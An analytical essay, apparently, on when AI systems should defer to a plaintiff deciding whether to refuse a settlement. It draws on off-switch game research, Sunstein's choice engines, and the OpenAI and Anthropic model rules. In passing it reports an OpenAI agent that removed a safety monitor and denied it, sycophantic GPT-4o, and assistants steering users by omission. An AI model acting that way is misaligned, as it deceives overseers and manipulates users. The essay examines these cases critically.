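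Waldron's standard is harder to meet because he wants officials to pay attention to a person's own view of how the law applies to her. Whether software can do that depends partly on what attention is. Aziz Huq, a legal scholar whom Abramowicz cites, would give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. That right would protect the plaintiff against an inaccurate machine, but it wouldn't help if she wanted a person to hear what her partner did to her.

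Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI judges to change what people want from courts. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from codified justice. Because AI judges would be efficient and at least look impartial, people might care less about discretion. Hearing values might then fall because people no longer expected a human hearing, and a machine that measured v afterwards could wrongly count the drop as a success.

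A cheap AI hearing could also replace a better human one. Once the AI hearing had caught most of the errors, a human hearing would prevent few more, and a court applying the cost-benefit test in *Mathews* could easily decide to drop the human hearing. People outside the dispute could also lose, because a private AI decision based on past awards sets no precedent.

These risks are much smaller if the AI hearing is optional. Suppose it costs each side $500 and the public nothing, gives the plaintiff the same 50% chance of winning, and is worth only $5,000 to her as a hearing, compared with $30,000 for a trial at the original prices.

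| | Settlement at $45,000 | AI hearing | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, including hearing value | +$45,000 | +$54,500 | +$60,000 |
| Defendant | −$45,000 | −$50,500 | −$70,000 |
| Public | $0 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $0 | +$4,000 | −$20,000 |

Forcing her into the AI hearing would cost her $5,500, compared with $15,000 for a forced settlement, and would produce a higher total. But force would be unnecessary, because the defendant saves $19,500 by avoiding a trial. He could pay her $6,000 to accept the AI hearing, and she, he and the public would all be better off than with a trial.

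## When a better forecaster should still defer

Suppose an AI system forecasts verdicts better than any lawyer and correctly gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning. That forecast alone doesn't determine whether she should refuse $45,000, because the answer also depends on her hearing value, v. The system can still have good reasons to defer to her, which means acting on her decision even when its own estimate favours the settlement.

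Developers can check a system's verdict forecasts against actual verdicts. If it gave each of 1,000 plaintiffs a 50% chance of winning and 700 won, the developers would know its forecasts were too low and could correct them. But courts don't report how much a hearing was worth to the person who was heard, so nobody can check forecasts of v in the same way.

Machines can do well on questions that have known correct answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined a rule for visual puzzles that replaced a person's answer with the model's when the model was clearly confident. The rule was more accurate than the other approaches, although the researchers calculated this from existing answers and didn't test the rule on new people. They also warn that a model can be confident and wrong.

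AI predictions are less accurate when the question is what people themselves prefer, on which they are the authority. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's workplace preferences with the answers of AI "digital twins" built to imitate them. In the first phase, the twins' average answers differed from people's on seven of the eight preferences. The twins overstated how much people cared about most of these, including sustainability and collaboration, and understated how much they cared about career development. Newer models may do better, but hearing value seems harder to predict than a taste for flexible hours, because few people have had a trial.

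*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should accept an AI system's recommendations by default where it has proved reliable, with a person making the final decision. By that standard, the plaintiff should probably accept the system's estimate of her odds, but the system has no comparable record of estimating v.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of when a machine should defer. In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and not acting is worth zero.

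If she knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore lets the robot keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. If π(U) is the chance that she allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. With a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

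For the rest of this section, suppose the plaintiff's v is $60,000 with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise, and that only she knows which. Her AI agent can accept the $45,000 offer now or wait for her to decide. Compared with a trial, accepting gains her $15,000 if v is zero and costs her $45,000 if v is $60,000, so accepting now loses her $3,000 on average. If the agent waits and she chooses correctly, it accepts only when v is zero, and her average gain is 0.7 × $15,000, or $10,500.

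This reasoning holds only if the machine is uncertain about the plaintiff's values and she is fairly good at acting on them. If the machine knew that v was zero, waiting would only give her a chance to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

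Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about people who can't distinguish options of nearly equal value. These close choices are the only ones in which a machine that is certain of their values does better by overriding them. In a lawsuit, however, a choice that is close for the plaintiff can be expensive for others. At v = $14,000, refusing costs her only $1,000 but costs the others $35,000.

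The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's only goal is to benefit the person who holds the switch. That assumption fits the plaintiff's own agent, but not a machine that maximizes total welfare. At v = $30,000, even a perfectly rational plaintiff would choose a trial that lowered total welfare by $20,000.

### Giving her the forecast

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true when the robot is the better forecaster. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems her computer has. Her assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for.

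| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations of code and system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. If the assistant always waits without revealing which code it has, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which yields an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. So a helpful machine can have reason not to defer, even to a rational person.

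If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could run only the code that matched and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if a machine can tell a person everything it knows, always deferring to her is optimal. If she can instead tell the machine everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Passing on only part of the information can make the machine defer less often.

The machine can give the plaintiff its forecast and the evidence behind it, but she may struggle to put a figure on v, so it seems better to send the forecast to her than v to the machine. That argument is weaker if she doesn't believe the forecast or can't use it, because the proof assumes a rational person who shares the machine's goal.

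### When obedience costs welfare

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of her orders. A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders. If she isn't perfectly rational, the best robot infers what she wants and sometimes disobeys. In the long run, disobedience helps most with people who make many mistakes, but the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

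This result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might value. When the researchers removed some of the things people cared about from the model, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant things did much less harm. The robot obeyed more often and still outperformed one that simply obeyed.

Suppose a machine's model of the plaintiff includes money and risk but not the value of being heard. If she accepts that her chance is 50% and dislikes gambling, nothing in the model could justify refusing $45,000. Milli and colleagues prove that their robot disobeys any order that no values in its model could justify. Such a machine would therefore always accept the offer and record a $15,000 benefit to her. If v were really $60,000, she would be $45,000 worse off.

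To detect this problem, they suggest having the robot obey for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and check how many of the orders make sense under its model. If too many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now.

This check can't distinguish a missing value from a common mistake. If 30% of plaintiffs refuse offers that look generous, they may want to be heard, or they may be overconfident. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person makes decisions. For example, a plaintiff's refusal is compatible with her dreading hearings and reliably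 choosing what she dreads. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd.

To rule that out, a machine needs assumptions about people that it can't learn from behaviour alone. Most of us would assume that the plaintiff doesn't seek out what she dreads, but it's harder to decide how far to trust her confidence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that once a model allows for bias and false beliefs, a few choices often aren't enough to identify what someone wants.

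### How often can she be wrong?

The machine could accept $45,000 in every case or defer to the plaintiff in every case. Let e be the chance that she chooses wrongly for herself, by refusing when v is zero or accepting when v is $60,000. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show how to make this comparison for any beliefs and any error rate. Compared with always settling, the average gain from deferring is:

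- **Her interests only:** 0.3 × $45,000 × (1 − e) − 0.7 × $15,000 × e = $13,500 − $24,000e
- **Everyone's interests:** 0.3 × $10,000 × (1 − e) − 0.7 × $50,000 × e = $3,000 − $38,000e

Deferring is better for her while e is below about 56%, but it raises total welfare only while e is below about 8%.

| Chance that she chooses wrongly | Effect of deferring on her | Effect of deferring on the total |
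|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$13,500 | +$3,000 |
| 5% | +$12,300 | +$1,100 |
| 20% | +$8,700 | −$4,600 |
| 50% | +$1,500 | −$16,000 |
| 60% | −$900 | −$19,800 |

Even if she chose by tossing a coin, deferring to her would be slightly better for her than always settling, because the trials she would miss by settling are worth so much to her. But her average v is $18,000, so always going to trial would gain her $3,000 on average, and her own agent wouldn't always settle. Deferring is better than always going to trial as long as e is below about 44%.

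The gap between 8% and 56% comes entirely from costs to other people. Every trial costs them $35,000, which reduces the gain from a justified trial from $45,000 to $10,000 and raises the loss from a mistaken one from $15,000 to $50,000. If e is 20%, she would be $8,700 better off on average if the machine deferred, so overriding her can't be justified as helping her.

These numbers also favour deference, because neither value of v is in the conflict zone, where the right choice for her lowers the total. If the higher value were $30,000 instead of $60,000, deferring would lower the total at every error rate.

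Nobody knows the value of e for real plaintiffs, and we can't take it from the California error rates because they measure bad results rather than bad decisions.

### Charging instead of guessing

If costs to others are the main reason to override her, a machine could charge her for them instead. If she had to pay $35,000 to go to trial, with $25,000 going to the defendant and $10,000 to the public, neither would be worse off if she did, and protecting them wouldn't require knowing v. Any remaining argument for overriding her would be paternalistic.

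The charge wouldn't raise the total if her error rate stayed the same. At e = 20%, deferring would still lose $4,600 on average, but she would bear all of it. The charge raises the total only if it leads her to make fewer mistakes, or at least fewer expensive ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people rarely make very costly mistakes. Applied to the plaintiff, the chance that she goes to trial is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is now her gain from a trial and β measures how erratic she is. If β is $15,000:

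| | No charge | $35,000 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trial when v is zero | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of a trial when v is $60,000 | 95% | 66% |
| Effect of deferring on the total | about −$6,600 | about +$800 |

With the charge, deferring is better than always settling, even though nobody has estimated v in her case. She sometimes gives up a trial she should have had. As with court fees, the right charge would also depend on bargaining and deterrence.

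A machine could also ask her to confirm her decision. Suppose e is 20%, there is no charge, and a trial goes ahead only if she insists twice. If her two answers were independent, she would insist on a pointless trial only 4% of the time and get a worthwhile one 64% of the time. The effect on the total would change from −$4,600 to +$520. Her answers are unlikely to be independent, though, since an overconfident plaintiff will probably still be overconfident a minute later. Showing her the forecast between the two questions might help more than just asking twice.

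*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) concludes that a machine designed to preserve people's power to reach their goals would sometimes ask for confirmation, partly because some actions are irreversible. Accepting a settlement offer is usually harder to undo than refusing one, because a plaintiff who settles can't normally revive her claim, while one who refuses may still be able to settle later. Such a machine would therefore have reason to confirm acceptances as well as refusals.

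*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that users should be able to override a machine's objection to a command. In one example, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, but the passenger needs to reach a hospital and forces it to turn. A legal assistant could likewise hold off on rejecting the $45,000 until the plaintiff had read its objections, and then follow her instructions.

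### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats v and e as fixed, but people would respond to the machine. Suppose it asks plaintiffs how much they value a hearing and allows a trial only above $50,000. A plaintiff with v = $30,000 would gain $15,000 by claiming $60,000. With a $35,000 charge, the same exaggeration would get her a trial that left her $20,000 worse off. Milli and colleagues point out that methods of learning values from behaviour usually assume that people act as if they were unaware of the machine, but lawyers would quickly make their clients aware of it.

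A single system can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. Suppose e is 10% and the machine estimates that 30% of plaintiffs have the high v. On that estimate, deferring would lower the total by $800 per case, so the machine always settles. If the true share is 50%, deferring would have raised the total by $2,000 per case. Over a million cases, the machine's error costs $2 billion.

A million people making separate mistakes could do as much harm, but their choices would leave some evidence. If half of them kept insisting on trials after seeing accurate forecasts, somebody might notice that hearings mattered more than expected. A machine that settled every case would prevent that evidence from appearing.

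People may also get worse at decisions they no longer make. *Epistemic Deference to AI* cites research on how automation erodes skills, and on experts who wrongly believe they still understand work that AI has taken over. In the example, if years of automatic settlements raised e from 5% to 10%, overriding people would start to raise the total, partly because the machine had made them worse at choosing. This concern applies more to lawyers than to plaintiffs, many of whom sue only once and get little practice anyway.

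Whoever sets the machine's objective gains power over all these cases. For instance, one could argue that the total shouldn't include the defendant's $25,000 loss, because much of it falls on defendants who owe the money. Without that loss, a trial costs others only $10,000, and deferring raises the total whenever e is below 37.5%, compared with 8% before. If e were 20%, this decision would determine whether every plaintiff in the example could refuse a settlement. Insurance companies would have a strong interest in the designers' choice.

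### The case for intervention

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about machines that steer people's choices. His *Brave New World?* (2024) describes "choice engines," which learn about a person's situation and preferences and recommend what to choose. A mildly paternalistic engine might suggest a retirement plan and let an employee choose another. A stronger one might make her click several more times or confirm her choice. The strongest would allow only the plan it rated best for her.

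He begins with the weaknesses of policies that treat everybody alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can change what people buy, but the average participant in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A policy can therefore improve the average choice and still make people worse off. AI could help those who would benefit and leave others alone.

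Sunstein separates internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves, from externalities. A study he cites found that car buyers gave $1.00 of future fuel costs only as much weight as $0.16 to $0.39 of the purchase price. If people make mistakes this large even with good information, he thinks a requirement may sometimes be better than a label. He generally prefers taxes for externalities such as pollution, but notes that fuel economy standards can reduce both kinds of cost. The Obama administration estimated that its standards would produce $633 billion in benefits, about 84% of which would come from drivers' savings on fuel.

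These are serious reasons to intervene, and some apply to the plaintiff. At v = $5,000, she imposes a $10,000 internality on herself and a $35,000 externality on others. A forced settlement would remove both. Unlike a general ban on trials, a personalized system could also let a plaintiff whose v was $60,000 go to trial.

But the argument for fuel standards holds only if drivers lose little else they value. Sunstein acknowledges that official estimates may overlook such losses, and that other research finds car buyers pay attention to fuel costs. The plaintiff might lose the hearing itself, which is also the hardest part to measure. Her case fits his milder engines better. One of these could show her the best option for herself and the best option for everyone, and let her choose between them.

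Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can correct people's mistakes while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. He also warns that these engines could be crude, have biases of their own, or serve the people who design them. He wants a strong presumption in favour of freedom of choice and legal safeguards against manipulation.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works." If we let people choose because they can best identify what is good for them, that reason disappears once a machine can identify it more accurately. The objection is strongest against a machine that could measure v. To defend the plaintiff's choice against that machine, someone would have to argue that choosing matters apart from its result.

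### Making autonomy part of welfare

A welfarist can count the value of choosing. Suppose the plaintiff values making the decision herself at k, whichever option she chooses. This is separate from v, because she loses k even if the machine makes the choice she would have made. With k included, deferring changes the total by $3,000 − $38,000e + k. At e = 20%, deferring raises the total if k is above $4,600. At k = $10,000, it raises the total if e is below about 34%.

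Adding k gives her choice more weight, but large enough losses to others can still outweigh it. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to measuring every part of a person's life on a single scale. They draw on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are able to do and be. In their model, a person's freedom is the whole set of lives available to her, so removing an option reduces her freedom even if she wouldn't have taken it. They also hold that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. If a fair hearing were part of that minimum, a machine couldn't trade it for $50,000, though a short hearing might be enough to meet the minimum.

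*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) brings autonomy into the first welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem normally takes people's preferences as given and assumes that they make their own choices. Perrier considers economies in which AI systems choose on people's behalf or influence what they want.

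In his model, a person's welfare depends on her goods, her rights and the institutions around her. Autonomy matters because people may value it directly and because they need it to form preferences that are really their own. Satisfying a desire that a machine implanted in someone isn't equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself.

Perrier proves that a competitive market is still efficient in this broader sense, but the proof requires strong assumptions:

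- Society settles in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI systems' welfare does.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned owner or legal protection.
- AI agents choose as the people they represent would want, or something such as liability corrects the difference.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation.
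- Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability.
- Nobody can influence prices, everyone chooses the best option they can afford, and people always want a little more of something that has a price.

A machine that accepts the $45,000 to maximize total welfare violates the third assumption unless something corrects its choices. A trial is worth v − $50,000 relative to settling under the machine's objective, but v − $15,000 to the plaintiff. The difference is always $35,000, the cost to other people. Perrier shows that such a gap limits how much a person can lose through her AI agent. The limit here is $35,000, and at v = $30,000 the plaintiff loses $15,000.

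The theorem doesn't establish whether she should have the final say. It applies to competitive markets, and a lawsuit between two former partners isn't one, because each can influence the size of the settlement. The theorem is also about efficiency, so it can't be used to judge whether other people's gain justifies her loss. And it compares only outcomes in which legally protected rights stay the same, so it takes as given any legal power she has to refuse a settlement and provides no reason to add that power if she lacks it.

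## What present AI systems are told and how they behave

Nobody has built the welfare-maximizing machine, but the plaintiff could already ask an AI assistant what to do about the $45,000. Two leading developers publish the rules they train their assistants to follow. OpenAI has the Model Spec for ChatGPT, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Suppose she asks each assistant to help her refuse the offer.

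### What OpenAI asks of GPT

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. GPT should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In a statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness "the foundation of this approach." Faithfulness means helping people pursue what matters to them.

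OpenAI does not intend GPT to be a welfare maximizer. In March 2026 it wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." Models should follow a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

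That is a reasonable worry for a company with so many users, but deferring to the chain of command isn't neutral either, because the chain includes the plaintiff but not the defendant and taxpayers who bear the $35,000 cost.

The new Spec also warns against a subtler kind of override, in which a model acts on what it thinks a person will eventually want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants and so substitute their own judgment for the person's, "risking paternalism or worse." GPT may consider how the plaintiff would respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise those points with her. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Gibbard's rule would fail this test because it infers a waiver from a person's preferences.

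### Helping her refuse

Under these rules, GPT should help the plaintiff refuse. Before it drafts the letter, it should tell her the odds, what a trial would bring her on average and how much she could lose. This might change her mind if she had overrated her chances, but it probably won't if she wants to be heard, and GPT should then write the letter.

The assistant should also look for something better than just typing up her refusal. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should check with users when it sees an opportunity they might want. At a hearing value (v) of $30,000, a settlement of $65,000 would suit both sides, so the obvious suggestion is a counteroffer. A short hearing might suit them even better.

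OpenAI now tells GPT not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the August and October versions of the Model Spec on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. When someone asks for help entering a risky contest, it seems right for the AI to state the odds and costs clearly once, but not to repeat them with every draft.

The same comparison gives an example about changing one's mind. A user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether he means this as an exception or would like to wait, because ordering the cake straight away would ignore his earlier request and refusing would give that request too much weight. Similarly, if the plaintiff had said in March that she didn't want the dispute to take over her life, GPT could remind her of that in June, but it couldn't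 hold her to it.

GPT must also distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred, which matters for v. If she has complained about her former partner in 40 earlier conversations, GPT might infer that she badly wants a hearing, or that she is angry and will regret a trial. Either guess could be right, but it isn't an instruction from her.

The Spec gives less guidance if she writes only, "Deal with this offer for me," because accepting and refusing would both obey her. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Accepting a settlement usually ends the claim for good, so GPT should ask her first. Asking would take a minute of her time, whereas accepting on her behalf would cost her $15,000 if v was $30,000.

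### When harm limits the help

GPT's firmest rules, which no user or developer can override, are mostly prohibitions. The 2025 version prohibited contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law, and Mowshowitz finds that the new version puts more emphasis on illegality and on exposing private information. The plaintiff does none of these things by turning down a settlement. If she asked GPT to forge an invoice, or to publish her former partner's medical records to frighten him into paying more, it should refuse.

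The $35,000 cost to other people comes under a weaker rule about side effects. GPT needs explicit and specific permission before it causes harm to others that goes beyond social norms, or burdens the user far more than her request implies. Suing a former partner is normal, so her trial probably doesn't go beyond those norms. If it did, the permission would presumably have to come from the plaintiff, who wants the trial, not the people who would pay for it. The rule therefore protects her from an agent that exceeds her request much better than it protects the defendant.

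OpenAI has also made this rule easier to set aside. 日本時事新聞 points out that in August the rule was at the top level, which nobody could override, and that in October OpenAI moved it to the level that users can change. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The October text is the eighth version since May 2024, so the rules could easily change again before a slow lawsuit reached trial.

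It is hard to say whether GPT would break a rule by leaving out the cost to others. Care, the fifth value, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But where several approaches are acceptable, GPT is supposed to point out important trade-offs if the user would probably want to compare them, and the plaintiff may not be interested in what judges cost. Still, a sentence about it would do her no harm, and she might care.

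OpenAI presents the five values partly as a way to handle tension between individual and social interests. It doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so GPT can't use the values to decide what to do when a person's refusal gains her $15,000 and costs others $35,000. In its March explanation, OpenAI says the preamble, with its broader goals, should help resolve ambiguities, which leaves a small opening for considering total welfare. Examples would help more, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The passage on paternalism uses an angry email that the sender might regret, which is a much easier case than a considered wish for a hearing.

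### When someone else gives the instructions

Instead of her own assistant, the plaintiff might be using one that the defendant's insurer runs and has instructed to encourage settlement. The insurer would be a developer in the chain of command, so its instructions would outrank hers. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that users may not know about a developer's instructions and may have different goals.

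OpenAI limits what the insurer could order the chatbot to do. It promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy," and the October revision left that promise unchanged. Telling the plaintiff that her chance of winning was 30% when the model estimated 50% would surely break the promise. But the chatbot could instead praise the offer, answer her questions truthfully and decline to discuss trials. She may well settle because of what it left out, and it isn't obvious that this counts as manipulation.

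In 2025 OpenAI justified giving developers broad freedom by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules would be "less competitive in an open market." This may be true of shopping assistants, but a litigant can't choose her opponent's insurer or take her case to a rival court.

A court could also use GPT to manage its cases and instruct it to recommend whatever gives the highest total welfare. GPT would then be calculating how to maximize welfare without having that goal itself, so OpenAI's decision not to give its models the goal doesn't prevent an institution from supplying it. The Spec's language is too general to settle whether the promise about autonomy would stop a court from acting on those recommendations against the plaintiff's wishes.

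### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how Claude should behave, and the company uses it in training. It describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" rather than a formula for total welfare. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

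In its announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its guidance so that Claude can apply broad principles to new situations. Anthropic keeps firm rules, called hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. It accepts that firm rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

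The worked case supports that argument. An assistant that followed a rule of recommending any offer above the average value of a trial would advise the plaintiff well at v = $5,000 but badly at v = $30,000. An assistant with good judgment would first find out why she wanted the trial.

The drawback is that she can't easily predict what Claude will do. The stakes in a $100,000 partnership dispute are presumably far too low to call for a hard constraint, so the answer depends on how Claude weighs its principles. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises a related problem with Anthropic's more specific guidelines, which cover areas such as legal advice. The critics welcome the decision to publish the constitution but find it unclear what sources these guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another.

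Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainline models, but some of the company's specialized models don't fully fit it. A litigant dealing with a court's purpose-built system would need to know which rules govern it.

### Do the models follow their rules?

Both companies admit that their models may fall short. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That task was different from giving legal advice, but hiding its actions would also be unacceptable in an AI negotiator.

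*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often a model would push the plaintiff towards a settlement. The gaps do show that testing a model gives better evidence of its behaviour than quoting its developer's rules.

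*SpecEval* describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Such flattery could directly affect lawsuits. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60% and doesn't value a hearing. She expects $40,000 from a trial, so she plans to take the $45,000 offer. If a flattering assistant then tells her that her case is stronger than she thinks, and she raises her estimate to 70%, she expects $50,000 and refuses the offer. Her real chance is still 50%, so the flattery costs her an expected $15,000 and other people $35,000, even though no one overrode her decision.

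Models also behave less predictably when their principles conflict. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog give the example of a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets business success against social equity. They found many cases where models resolved such conflicts differently, and they argue that unclear specifications make training less effective by giving models mixed signals. The plaintiff's request involves a similar conflict between helping her do what she has chosen and caring about the people who would pay for it. Two assistants could therefore treat her differently even if their developers had published the same rules.

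### Tests of support for users' decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which comes closer to the plaintiff's situation, tests assistants on six behaviours related to human agency. Language models write and check the simulated users' questions, and a language model grades the assistants' answers. The assistants showed low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours.

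Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst on "Avoid Value Manipulation." For the plaintiff, that behaviour may matter more than the overall score. An assistant could ask good questions and explain the odds well, but still talk her out of caring about a hearing. She would then accept the $45,000 freely, and nobody would count it as an override.

The models in both 2025 tests are now old, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 family. But newer models may not support human agency any better, since *HumanAgencyBench* found that this support didn't consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions.

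Another limitation of simulated users is that they have nothing at stake. A language model can write a convincing message from someone who wants her day in court, but there is no true v behind it. Graders can therefore judge whether the assistant respected the wishes expressed in the message, but not whether its advice left anyone better off.

A test also has to predict how a model will behave outside the test. OpenAI now tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, so that its behaviour in tests will match its behaviour in use. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. His point applies to advice, since the main effect of telling the plaintiff to settle is that she may settle.

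### Testing for paternalism and for welfare maximization

If an assistant regularly discouraged people from going to trial, it might be doing so to protect them from a loss or to protect everyone else. Changing one number at a time in the worked case would show which reason applied.

| | Original case | Offer raised to $60,000 | Public cost raised to $110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs her, before v | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
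| Refusing costs other people | $35,000 | $20,000 | $135,000 |
| Refusing costs in total, before v | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| A paternalistic assistant | – | Resists more | Resists no more |
| A welfare-maximizing assistant | – | Resists no more | Resists more |

If the offer is higher, she gives up more, but the total stays the same. A higher public cost changes the total without affecting her own position. An assistant that followed OpenAI's rules would write the letter in all three cases. It would tell her about the larger loss in the middle column and might mention the larger public cost in the last one.

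Researchers would need to repeat each version many times and measure more than outright refusals. An assistant can also resist by adding warnings, writing a weak letter or lowering its estimate of her chances. A lowered estimate is the easiest to detect, because nothing in the table affects her 50% chance of winning. If the forecast fell to 40% when the public cost rose, the assistant would be misleading her for other people's benefit.

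Even good results would only show how a system behaves in a test. Real legal advice goes on for months, while the client leaves things out, gets angry, hears from a lawyer and receives new offers. So far, the main evidence about AI advice in real disputes is lawyers' complaints about clients who consult AI, and these have no comparison group. A better study would give some litigants with real claims an AI assistant and others ordinary help, record each side's forecasts and offers, and ask the litigants a year later whether they would make the same choice.
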